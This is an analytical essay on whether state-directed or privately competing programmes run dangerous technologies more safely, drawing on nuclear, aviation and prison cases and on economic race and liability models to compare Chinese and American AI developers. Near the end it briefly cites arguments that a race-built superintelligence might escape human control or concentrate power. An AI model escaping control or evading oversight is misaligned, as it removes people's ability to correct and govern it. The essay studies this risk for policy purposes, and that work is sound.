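# Safety in state-directed and privately competing high-risk technology programmes, and what it suggests about Chinese and American AI developers

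## What is being compared, and how safety is measured

Governments and companies have both built and run some of the most dangerous technologies of the past century. Soviet ministries operated the country's nuclear reactors, and NASA, an American federal agency, flew the space shuttle. In the United States, competing airlines carry most air passengers and private utilities run most power plants. Economists, political scientists and accident investigators have long argued over which arrangement harms fewer people. A government has no shareholders to please, but it may inspect itself, and it can hide an accident in ways that no company can. A company can lose its customers after a disaster, but it may also skimp on safety to stay ahead of a rival.

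People now ask the same question about artificial intelligence (AI). *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025), a study of what direct US government control might look like, begins by noting that AI development happens mainly in the private sector, with minimal oversight. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of mental work.) Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, argue that market incentives pulled both companies away from their original safety missions, and that both should become government agencies if investors give up on them. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, thinks AI is too dangerous for private ownership. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has mused that it might be better if building AGI were a government project, as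 quoted in Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes government control and says that every technological revolution eventually brings such calls, always in the name of safety, security or jobs.

The argument is also made about countries. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, describes a favourite American claim, that the United States cannot slow down because China is its rival, and replies that Beijing's obsession with control gives it little reason to let autonomous machines operate unchecked. Most of the leading AI developers in both countries are companies, so comparing China with the United States is not the same as comparing state with market. Findings about government-owned and private power plants therefore cannot be applied directly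 to the two countries.

### Four things that "state or private" runs together

A government can direct a programme without owning it. *Soft Nationalization*, an essay on how Washington might come to control AI companies, predicts that the government will use a changing set of policy tools and leave the companies in private hands. Safety probably depends less on ownership than on who sets the goals, supplies the money and picks the senior people. A programme is state-directed if a government does all three, whoever owns it. A privately competing developer chooses its own projects and has to win customers, investors or a technical lead.

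Rivalry is separate from ownership. A private utility may have no competitors in its region, while a state project may have fierce ones abroad. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which compares corporate, national and allied AI projects, warns that other states might respond to a state project by racing, and might take shortcuts on safety. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* points out that teams inside a single project can race each other too. It also notes that rivals have reason to scrutinise one another's systems and to publish safety research, so it is unclear whether rivalry makes development more or less safe.

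Another factor is whether a plant has an independent regulator, meaning an inspecting body that does not answer to the people responsible for output. Both government and private plants can have or lack one.

The last is speech, meaning whether staff can report hazards they see and whether journalists can publish them. An organisation's reporting culture consists of the habits and rules that determine whether its staff can speak up.

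Four programmes show how little these have to move together.

| Programme | Owner | Rivals | Inspector | Staff and press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet reactor (Chernobyl, before 1986) | The state | None, but heavy production targets | Weak and not independent | Secret police on site, no free press |
| NASA (shuttle era) | The state | None at home | Largely NASA itself | Free press, open hearings in Congress |
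| American electric utility with a reactor | Usually investors | Usually few or none | Separate federal agency | Free press, published inspection reports |
| Chinese AI start-up | Founders and investors | Many | State bodies that also promote the industry | Press under party control |

The evidence for the Soviet row is the firmest. IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), in which the International Atomic Energy Agency's safety advisers revised their first account of the disaster, found that the Soviet regulator did not work independently and could not counter pressure for production. An accident at a reactor of the same type in Leningrad in 1975 had exposed major weaknesses, but the operators at Chernobyl did not know its nature or causes. The KGB was monitoring the plant. LB.ua (2026), a Ukrainian news site, describes archive files on agents who posed as power station employees and reported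 that the Ukrainian energy ministry lacked experience of running nuclear plants. Some warnings did reach the security service in secret, but the people who needed them were the operators at other plants.

NASA and the Soviet reactor were both government-owned, but they had little else in common. For most of NASA's history no other American organisation could fly astronauts, although it did race the Soviet Union to the Moon. Konisky and Teodoro (2016) argue in *When Governments Regulate Governments* that government agencies face no direct competition from other firms and rarely face elimination. NASA's own managers decided whether a shuttle was fit to launch, but they could not stop journalists and members of Congress from asking about it afterwards.

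The American utility is private, but it is not a typical competitive firm. Konisky and Teodoro note that most private utilities are monopolies whose prices a regulator controls, which lets them recover the cost of safety equipment from customers through a legal process. A utility that runs a reactor must also satisfy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC says that utilities are responsible for meeting its rules and that its inspectors check whether they do. GAO, Congress's auditor, describes oversight that combines physical inspections with numerical indicators of plant performance. Congress created the NRC in 1975 by splitting an older agency that had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. According to AI Analytics, the inspection reports and the reports of abnormal events are public.

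A Chinese AI start-up faces far more competition than the utility does. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* lists six well-funded start-ups alongside Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and ByteDance. It also describes how competition pushed Baidu to release a model openly, although its chief executive had argued for keeping models closed. The start-ups' money comes from private investors. *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reported that DeepSeek, the best known of them, was raising at least $12 billion in October 2026 with Tencent's backing.

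Inspection is harder to classify. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, invited Chinese companies to register for its safety assessments, and *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that the authorities have begun building their own benchmark. Because the ministry also promotes the industry, CAICT looks more like the American arrangement before 1975 than an independent regulator in the sense used above. The party controls the Chinese press, and *Guided Intelligence* (Colville, Yang and colleagues) treats "information guidance" as part of the country's AI strategy. It is much less clear how freely an engineer at a Chinese AI company could report a dangerous test result.

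An American AI start-up would be similar to the Chinese one in ownership and competition. The larger differences are likely to be in who inspects them and who is allowed to speak out, neither of which is covered by the phrase "state or private".

Chernobyl and an American reactor differ in owner, inspector and press, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one of these. Konisky and Teodoro's study deserves more weight because it comes closer to isolating the effect of ownership. It compares government-owned and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in one country, under the same environmental laws and the same federal agency. About 11 per cent of the power plants and 89 per cent of the larger water utilities in the study are government-owned, so it includes plenty of both kinds.

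### Two meanings of "public"

The word "public" has two meanings in this literature. Konisky and Teodoro use it for facilities that a government owns, and find that these break environmental rules more often than private ones. Shive, Forster and Scheinkman (2020), in *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms*, use it for companies with shares on the stock market, and find that independent private firms are less likely than public ones to pollute and to incur penalties from the Environmental Protection Agency.

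The two results have almost nothing to do with each other, though they sound alike. An electric utility with shares on the New York exchange counts as private in the first study and as public in the second. The confusion will get worse with AI. Schneier and Sanders note that OpenAI and Anthropic both filed in June 2026 to sell shares to the public. A listing would make them "public companies" without bringing them any closer to government ownership. "Government-owned" and "stock-market-listed" are clumsier terms, but they avoid this confusion.

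### Deaths per unit of activity

A safety record measures harm, or dangerous events, per unit of activity. Deaths are the natural place to start, because they matter most and are hard, though not impossible, to hide. It is difficult to decide what to count and which unit of activity to divide by.

Aviation researchers have thought about this more carefully than most. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang, in Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), go through the usual rates and find something wrong with each. Fatal accidents per 100,000 flying hours treats a crash that kills one passenger in 300 the same as one that kills everybody, and it divides by hours although most accidents happen near take-off or landing. Deaths per passenger carried makes a full aircraft that hits a mountain look three times worse than one that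 is a third full, when the failure was the same. They prefer the chance of dying on a flight picked at random:

Q = V / N

A passenger's risk of death per flight is V/N, where N is the number of flights and V is the sum of the share of passengers killed on each flight. A flight on which a fifth of the passengers die adds 0.2 to V. For the large established American airlines from 1987 to 1996, V was 6.63 and N was 44.7 million, a risk of roughly 1 in 6.5 million per flight. There were only 15 fatal accidents in that period, so chance could explain the differences between these airlines.

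Coal mining has its own measure, deaths per million tons of coal. Because it divides by output, the rate falls when a mine buys better machines and digs more coal with fewer people, even if an hour underground is as dangerous as before. It also leaves out miners who die of lung disease years later.

Death figures can miss serious hazards in technologies whose accidents are rare and huge. The control rods at Chernobyl had a design fault that could briefly raise the reactor's power when operators tried to shut it down. Staff at another Soviet plant, Ignalina, discovered the fault in 1983, but nobody corrected it. Judged by deaths, the design looked as safe in 1985 as it would have with sound rods. The problem is worse for frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, because there is also no agreed unit of activity for calculating a rate.

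### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses are far more common than disasters, so they give researchers more data, and they can expose a fault before it kills anyone. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an American campaigning group, reviewed a year of near misses at US reactors and found that many involved problems that the plants' own tests and inspections had missed for years, sometimes decades.

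Near misses are a poor way to rank operators, though. Barnett and Wang compared the non-fatal incident rates of the major American airlines with their passengers' risk of death between 1990 and early 1996. The correlations were all negative, from −0.10 for minor incidents to −0.34 for serious accidents, whereas a good proxy for danger would have shown a clearly positive correlation. From the early 1970s to the mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled while the risk of death fell by two-thirds.

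Careful airlines may report more incidents, which could explain part of the negative correlation. The *Aviation Safety Data Accessibility Study* says that carriers themselves report many types of incident to the federal aviation regulator, and that researchers do not agree on what counts as safety data. But reporting habits cannot explain the whole pattern, because the correlation is most negative for serious accidents, which are the hardest to leave unreported. Some of the pattern is probably noise, since there are so few airlines and crashes. It is safer to draw only Barnett and Wang's modest conclusion that safety staff should study every incident, but nobody should use the number of incidents to measure how safe an airline currently is.

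### Rule violations

Studies of ownership rely heavily on violations because regulators keep long lists of them, but a violation is listed only when someone finds it. Claims Journal's *Uneven Enforcement Suspected at Nuclear Plants* reports a congressional study that found the number of violations at American reactors varied widely by region, which pointed to differences between inspectors' offices more than between plants.

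Violations also differ in what they show about safety. The American water utilities in Konisky and Teodoro's data averaged 0.15 health violations a year, such as too much of a contaminant in the water, and 0.69 monitoring violations, such as failing to take samples often enough. Monitoring violations can conceal health violations, because a skipped test can't detect a contaminant. Rules may also be a poor guide to danger. When Soviet delegates explained Chernobyl to foreign experts in 1986, they blamed operators for breaking the rules, but some of those rules appeared only after the accident, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

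### Published test results

AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and the results provide a measure of safety that older industries mostly lack. In principle this measure is attractive because it concerns the hazard itself and does not require anyone to be hurt first. Many developers also publish a safety framework that sets out which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them.

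Published safety results show only what developers choose to disclose. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarises a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 model releases from nine Chinese companies. Only 31 had a published safety result that researchers could match to the model, and 813 had no safety disclosure at all, though the companies could have run tests privately. A detailed report can also make a model look safer than it is, because the developer usually chooses the tests and decides what counts as passing. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

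### Safety or silence

Near misses, violations and, to a lesser degree, deaths share a weakness that simple arithmetic makes plain:

recorded events = events that happened × share that someone detects and reports

A hypothetical plant that has 20 dangerous events in a year and records 90 per cent of them will show 18 on paper. Another that has 40 and records a quarter of them will show 10, so it will appear almost twice as safe despite having twice as many dangerous events.

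This matters when comparing state and private operators, because they may differ both in how many accidents they have and in how many they record. A government that owns the plant, employs the inspector and controls the newspapers can lower the recorded number without preventing any accidents. A company that fears lawsuits or a falling share price also has a motive to lower it, but less power to do so. Sometimes missing data exclude a country altogether. Barnett and Wang's world study left out the former Soviet Union because complete data were not available.

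Researchers can correct for some of this. Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, used more than a thousand NRC inspections to model how often violations occurred, allowing for violations that inspectors missed or that persisted from one visit to the next. Konisky and Teodoro ran simplified models of this kind on their air pollution data and got results similar to their main ones. For drinking water, they argue that any bias in what states report probably hides violations by government-owned utilities, so the true gap would be larger than the one they found. Corrections like these need many inspections of many similar plants, and frontier AI developers in China and the United States have had no comparable inspections.

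## What economic models predict about ownership, liability and racing

Because there are so few inspections to draw on, predictions about the safety of AI developers have to rely on economic theory. Economists have studied four relevant kinds of decision-maker: a contractor who runs a service for the government, a firm that could cause more harm than it can pay for, an official with a career to protect, and a developer racing against rivals. Each weighs the cost of care against only part of the harm from an accident. The parties who bear the rest of the harm differ among the four cases, as do the remedies.

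### Contractors and the quality a contract leaves out

In *The Proper Scope of Government*, Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997) ask when a government should run a service with its own staff and when to pay a private firm instead. They start from the fact that no contract can list everything the government wants. A prison contract can specify what kind of guards to hire, but it is very hard to write down in advance when a guard may use force. In their model, the owner of the facility decides whatever the contract leaves open.

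The manager of the facility can put effort into two things. Effort e on cutting costs saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e). Effort i on improving quality is worth β(i) to society after the extra expense. The manager and the government can both see these changes, but neither could prove them to a court, so an enforceable contract can't cover them. Society's gain from the manager's efforts is

gain = c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i

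A private contractor can cut costs without permission. It keeps the whole saving, c(e), and has no financial reason to care about the damage to quality, b(e). It earns money from improving quality only if the government agrees to pay more, and the model assumes that the two sides split that gain equally. A government manager needs permission both to cut costs and to improve quality. The manager and the government therefore bargain over the saving minus the damage, which removes the incentive to save money at the expense of quality. But the manager receives at most half the gain, and less if the government can hire a replacement and keep the idea.

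An invented example shows both effects. Suppose a plant manager could spend $2 million worth of effort on a thinner maintenance schedule that saves $10 million but adds $9 million in expected damage. Society would lose $1 million. A contractor would gain $8 million and go ahead. A government manager would get at most half of the $1 million left after damage, too little to justify the effort. Now suppose the same effort could produce a better alarm system with a net value of $5 million before counting the effort. A contractor would receive $2.5 million and build it. A government manager who is easy to replace might receive only $1.25 million and so would not build it.

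The contractor always has lower costs than the state, but quality can be better or worse. State provision is better when the damage from cost-cutting nearly cancels the savings, provided that also either new ideas would improve quality little or government staff have almost as much reason as a contractor to pursue them. Corruption in government purchasing strengthens the case for the state. Private provision is better where cost-cutting does little harm, as in rubbish collection.

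Hart and colleagues illustrate harmful cost-cutting with ESMOR, a company that ran a detention centre in New Jersey for the US immigration service. ESMOR won the contract with a low bid that assumed cheap staff, then hired people who had previously guarded goods in warehouses, which the contract turned out to allow. When a riot broke out in June 1995, the guards ran away and called the police from a pay phone. The immigration service also reported that ESMOR had told its guards not to share information with the government officials on site. This is a single case, and Hart and colleagues concede that there is no systematic evidence on the quality of public and private prisons.

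They argue that private firms should design and build weapons, because a contract can require a missile to pass performance tests and because new ideas are so valuable. But they argue that the state should hold nuclear weapons, since a private owner could threaten to withhold them in an emergency, or even to use them against the country. A general could make the same threats, but a government can dismiss a general on suspicion, whereas it would have to wait for a private owner to break the contract.

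Frontier AI resembles both cases in some ways. Customers can test a model's capabilities about as easily as an army can test a missile. It is much harder to specify how thoroughly a developer should look for dangerous behaviour, just as it is hard to specify how prison guards should behave. Most AI companies do not run a service for the government, but Hart and colleagues point out that any regulatory policy can also be read as an incomplete contract, so a regulated company can likewise cut corners in ways the rules don't cover.

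Hart and colleagues assume in their model that cost-cutting never does more damage than it saves, which is doubtful for any very dangerous technology. Skipping a safety test on a reactor or an AI model could save a few million dollars but cause far more than that in expected harm. Dropping the assumption strengthens the case for state ownership, as long as the government is honest and understands the risk.

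Competition could help in principle. If customers can judge quality and switch supplier, a private owner has to charge less when quality slips. Hart and colleagues expect this to work better for schools than for hospitals, because patients often can't tell whether a hospital has skimped on their care. It would probably be even less effective at preventing AI disasters, because many of the victims might never have been customers.

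### Firms that cannot pay for the harm

The usual remedy for harm done to strangers is to let them sue, which should lead a firm to take the right amount of care without government instruction if it expects to pay for every accident. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows why this fails when the firm's assets are smaller than the harm it could cause. Such a firm is called judgment-proof because it can lose no more than it has, even if a court orders it to pay more.

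Let x be the amount spent on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, h the harm, and y the firm's assets. Society wants the firm to minimise the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x) × h

A firm that doesn't mind risk minimises the cost of care plus its own expected loss:

x + p(x) × y

If y is smaller than h, the firm takes too little care.

Suppose an AI developer has $10 billion in assets and a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 billion in harm, and that it could halve that chance by spending $200 million. Expected harm would fall from $1 billion to $500 million, so society would gain more than the developer spent. But the developer can lose no more than its assets, so its own expected loss would fall only from $100 million to $50 million, and it would not spend the money.

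Under strict liability, where the developer pays for any accident it causes, it would need $40 billion before taking care made financial sense, because half a per cent of $40 billion is $200 million, the cost of the care. Under a negligence rule, where it pays only if it failed to take proper care, $20 billion is enough, because taking care frees it from liability altogether and so saves the full 1 per cent. This is why Shavell finds the problem less severe under negligence, although a developer with $10 billion would still skip the care. The negligence rule also depends on a court being able to say what proper care was, which would be difficult for a new kind of AI system.

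The same arithmetic also affects which projects go ahead. Under strict liability, the developer would launch a project that earns it $300 million, because its expected liability without extra care is $100 million, even though the expected harm to society is $1 billion. Shavell's own example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

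A big, diversified company should be more careful than a start-up with the same technology, because it has more to lose. That prediction applies equally in China and the United States, whether the company is state-owned or private. But every company is judgment-proof for harms in the trillions, because none could pay the full damages.

Judgment-proof firms have little reason to buy liability insurance voluntarily. Someone with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses that would otherwise have fallen on the victims. Governments can make insurance compulsory, and the premium then forces the firm to consider the full expected harm before it starts. Whether the firm also takes more care depends on whether the insurer can observe its care. Shavell imagines a utility with $200 million of its own and a compulsory policy for $1 billion. If the insurer can't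 tell how well the utility trains its operators, the utility may train them worse than it would have without insurance, because its own $200 million is no longer at risk. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) confirms that compulsory cover improves incentives when insurers can observe care and weakens them when they can't. Most AI developers publish so little that an insurer would struggle to observe their care.

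A government could instead require developers to hold a minimum level of assets, although this would shut out small firms that could pay for the expected harm but not the worst case. It could also threaten managers with prison, or regulate safety directly. Direct regulation can work whatever the firm's wealth, but only if the regulator knows what to require. A firm that follows the rules also doesn't pay for the remaining risk, so it may take on too many dangerous projects. Shavell thinks some combination would probably be best.

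In the American nuclear industry, Congress made the problem worse by deliberately capping what reactor owners owe the public after an accident. It did so through the Price-Anderson Act, to encourage investment. *Preparing for the Improbable* (Dubin and Rothwell, 1987) describes the law as it stood a year after Chernobyl. Private insurers covered the first $160 million. The owner of every reactor in the country would then contribute up to $5 million, which brought the total to about $660 million, and the industry owed nothing beyond that. The firm whose reactor had failed would pay the same $5 million as everyone else. Congress has since raised the total to many times that amount, but a cap remains.

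Dubin and Rothwell calculated how soon a utility would install a new safety system that cut the chance of an accident by a tenth, from 0.03 to 0.027 per cent. Under the existing law, the most profitable time to install it was 3.8 years after the regulator called for it. Raising each owner's contribution from $5 million to $65 million shortened the delay only slightly, to just under 3.6 years. Adding a 30 per cent discount for owners who installed the system shortened it to less than 1.7 years. These figures come from assumed costs rather than the behaviour of real utilities, but they suggest that tying a firm's payments to its own safety matters more than raising payments for everybody.

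Even without liability, a private owner has strong reasons to prevent an accident that would mostly destroy its own property. Dubin and Rothwell note that the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 showed that an accident can cost the utility more than it costs the public. The clean-up alone was expected to cost about $1 billion. This incentive may help explain why American reactors did not become visibly less safe after electricity markets were opened to competition. Shavell's model matters most for accidents like Chernobyl, where most of the damage falls on other people.

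### Officials with a career to lose

A government that owns a dangerous plant is much less likely than a company to be judgment-proof, because it can pay for far more harm. But the money comes from taxpayers. The official who decides whether to shut the plant for repairs can lose their career but won't pay the damages.

The theory behind this case comes from the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom. As Hart and colleagues summarise it, someone with a strong incentive to pursue one goal may neglect others. Output is easy to measure and reward. Safety mostly consists of things that don't happen. A simple version of the official's calculation is

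payoff = reward for output − (chance of an accident × chance it comes to light × cost of a lost career)

Suppose an official would lose a career they value at $5 million, counting status as well as salary, if a disaster came to light. As before, a precaution would halve a 1 per cent chance of a disaster costing $100 billion. It would also slow production, and the official would miss a target worth $20,000 in pay and promotion prospects. If every disaster comes to light, the precaution is worth $25,000 to the official (half a per cent of $5 million), so the official takes it. If half of all disasters can be concealed, it is worth $12,500, and the official skips it. Neither decision depends on the $100 billion loss, because the official weighs only personal gains and losses.

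Officials are therefore also judgment-proof, and for much smaller accidents than companies are, because losing a career is the same penalty whether an accident kills ten people or ten thousand. The threat of punishment gives them more reason to prevent the larger accident only if it is harder to hide or could send them to prison.

In this model, harsher punishment encourages both precaution and concealment. Doubling the cost of a lost career to $10 million would persuade the official to take the precaution even when half of all accidents stay hidden, but it would also double what the official gains by concealing an accident. China's death ceilings, which tie officials' promotion to the number of accidental deaths in their province, could reduce reported deaths through either effect, and the model alone doesn't determine which is larger. Punishment works best where an independent inspector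 or a free press already makes accidents difficult to hide.

The calculation above applies equally to managers of private companies, who also have careers and whose bonuses often depend on output, but they would have to silence more people. A plant manager at a private utility can mislead the board for a while, but can't normally give orders to the regulator or the newspapers. An official in a one-party state may have allies who can give orders to both.

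The contractor model starts from a more favourable assumption about government, that officials want what society wants. Hart and colleagues then drop that assumption and find that politicians may privatise too much or too little. A corrupt politician may privatise too much, because selling a facility cheaply can earn a larger bribe than appointing someone to run it. The buyer's ownership is secure, while an appointee could lose the job at any time. A politician who depends on the votes of public employees tends to privatise too little. Officials may also fail to enforce the contracts they sign. In the ESMOR case, the immigration service could have done more to hold the company to its obligations.

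### Developers in a race

None of these models includes a rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) provides the standard model of how a rival could affect safety. In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability, c, with every value between 0 and µ equally likely. It chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

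The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The trade-off is simplest when no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e, so the expected benefit is

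ε × s × e / µ

The cost is a higher risk of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which is

ε / n

Teams stop cutting safety when the two are equal, which gives

s = µ / (e × n)

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. More teams, more enmity or a smaller spread of capability all make it larger. With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent.

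Teams behave differently once they have information. A team that knows only its own capability will take risks if it is weak and be careful if it is strong. If everyone knows everything, what matters is the leader's margin over the second team, Δ. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its safety to Δ below the leader's. It gives up trying when the leader's safety is no higher than Δ/e, so the leader can afford to be careful only if it is well ahead. Putting µ = 2 into the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues gives these chances of disaster:

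| Enmity | Teams | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Surprisingly, the race in this model is generally more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. But when both enmity and µ are low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own. For example, with two teams and both values at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 per cent if all capabilities are known and 78 per cent if each team knows only its own.

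Having more teams can also reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability and µ is high. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With µ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7 to 4.0 per cent.

The percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts, because nobody knows the value of µ or e for real AI developers and the model leaves out a great deal. In the model, teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to one another or pause, and the most careful competitor gains nothing from its reputation. The model also treats companies and governments identically, so it shows that rivalry alone can produce recklessness under either kind of owner.

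There is some evidence that people do behave this way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a laboratory game about an imaginary AI race were more inclined to choose unsafe over safe development when they were behind, and that they also reacted to their opponent's previous moves. Players in a game risk very little compared with the head of a company or a ministry, so the experiment is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

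### How later models change the picture

In the original model by Armstrong and colleagues, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. Its "decisiveness" parameter sets how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. At zero, chance alone decides the winner, and at very high values the model matches the original. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Public information about capabilities is riskier than private information only when decisiveness is high, so the warning about too much information applies mainly to those races. In less decisive races, public information is safer because states often discover that they are far apart and compete less.

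*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a leader and a laggard who each decide when to deploy a risky technology. If they are only moderately hostile, or if the laggard is weak, the laggard doesn't deploy the technology before it has caught up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the same line of work finds that a wide gap makes the race safer when hostility is low and more dangerous when it is high. A big American lead over China could therefore be reassuring or alarming, depending on how hostile the two sides are.

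*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide a limited budget between speed and safety. In the model, each firm puts a larger share into speed as the number of firms grows. Beyond a critical number, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good, because they would suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival anyway and may as well try to win. Restricting computing power makes a disaster less likely when there are more firms than this critical number, but more likely when there are fewer, because firms would have spent some of the lost resources on safety.

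Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that the advantage of being first can lead firms to release products too early, especially when their technology is similar. But a firm may also wait to learn from what happens to a competitor's product.

In two recent models, developers can watch and respond to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms advancing a technology that becomes more dangerous as it improves, where each firm can stop for good at any time. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop, though never earlier than a monopolist would. If firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped, in some outcomes neither ever stops and disaster is certain. When each firm thinks its rival might be one that never stops, disaster is certain if trust is low enough. Better monitoring can do harm at intermediate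 levels of trust, because it encourages each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

The second model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows firms to pause and resume. It assumes that safety research advances at a steady rate and that danger arises only when AI capability gets ahead of it. If the danger is low compared with the profits, both firms race. If it is high, the leader waits for safety research to catch up. In between, either outcome is possible. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their most advanced models, because a firm that abandons restraint can then build a larger lead before its rival notices.

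This is compatible with the finding that information makes races more dangerous, because the models are about different kinds of information. Armstrong and colleagues consider what teams know about each other's strength before making a single, final choice, while Fudenberg and Koh consider whether a developer can observe and respond to a rival slowing down. Real developers make many choices over several years, so the second kind is probably more relevant to them.

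Danger may restrain the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model too little. They care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, and they ignore everyone else's losses. They will therefore race when the risk is low for them, even though it could be far too high for society. In that respect they resemble Shavell's judgment-proof firm.

### Would one national project be safer?

If rivalry causes the danger, a government could remove some of the danger by merging its country's developers into one. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for something like this in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He predicted that the US government would take charge of building AGI by 2027 or 2028, and argued that it should, because private companies could not protect their secrets from Chinese spies and no start-up should control such a powerful technology. He also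 argued that a secure lead over China would give the project time to slow down at the most dangerous stage and work on safety.

The contractor model offers some support for state ownership. If AGI is more like a nuclear arsenal than a missile design, the state has good reason to hold it, because a government can remove a disloyal official sooner than it can prove that a company has broken the rules. A single project would also stop American companies from cutting corners to beat each other.

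But a merger wouldn't remove the foreign rival. In the simplest version of the race model, the chance of disaster depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams. With two American companies, one Chinese developer, µ = 1 and enmity at 0.6, the chance of disaster is 44 per cent. Merging the two American companies lowers it to 17 per cent if enmity stays the same. If the merger makes the Chinese side more fearful and enmity rises to 0.9, the chance returns to 44 per cent, and any further rise makes the merger more dangerous than the three-way race. The model also treats all rivals as equally hostile, which probably makes the merger look safer than it would be. Two American companies are unlikely to fear each other's success as much as Washington and Beijing do, so a merger would remove only the milder rivalry.

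Forethought doubts whether a merger would reduce racing, and also questions whether it would protect better against spies. A single project could have better security, but it would attract more determined attempts to break in. Forethought tentatively opposes a merger, mainly because one project would put too much power in too few hands.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the reason for racing to build superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) is self-defeating. A government would race only if it believed the result would give it overwhelming power. But an AI that powerful would give a rival strong reason to attack before the project succeeded, might escape control, and would give whoever ran it at home enough power to overturn democratic checks. A country would have to survive all three dangers to win. Katzke and Futerman conclude that both sides would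 be better off holding back, provided each can trust the other to do so. This is close to the middle case in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where racing and restraint can each be stable. Fudenberg and Koh note that their results might apply to competition between the United States and China as well as between firms.

The Manhattan Project is a real example of a government programme with no domestic competitor and an enemy abroad. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount how the physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and privately urged the government to delay so that the team could do more calculations. These showed that ignition was very unlikely, but Teller and others remained worried until after the first test. The hurry was partly due to uncertainty about Germany's progress. Albert Einstein later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would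 have done nothing for the bomb." State control did not prevent the Americans from overestimating Germany, and wartime secrecy made the mistake harder to correct.

Later writers expect similar pressures on AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race between states would encourage secrecy and make cooperation on safety research much harder, and that officials might come to accept a double-digit chance of losing control if the alternative was falling behind. It warns that market competition between private developers could also lead programmers to loosen restraints.

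Some American officials already talk in these terms. Lawfare, a website on national security law, quotes Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Vice President Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans dependent on Chinese AI. These statements are some evidence of what the leaders of a government AGI project would reward, though they don't prove that it would be reckless, and Hegseth was talking about using AI in weapons and other military systems. The model of the official's career suggests that what leaders reward matters more than who owns the computers.

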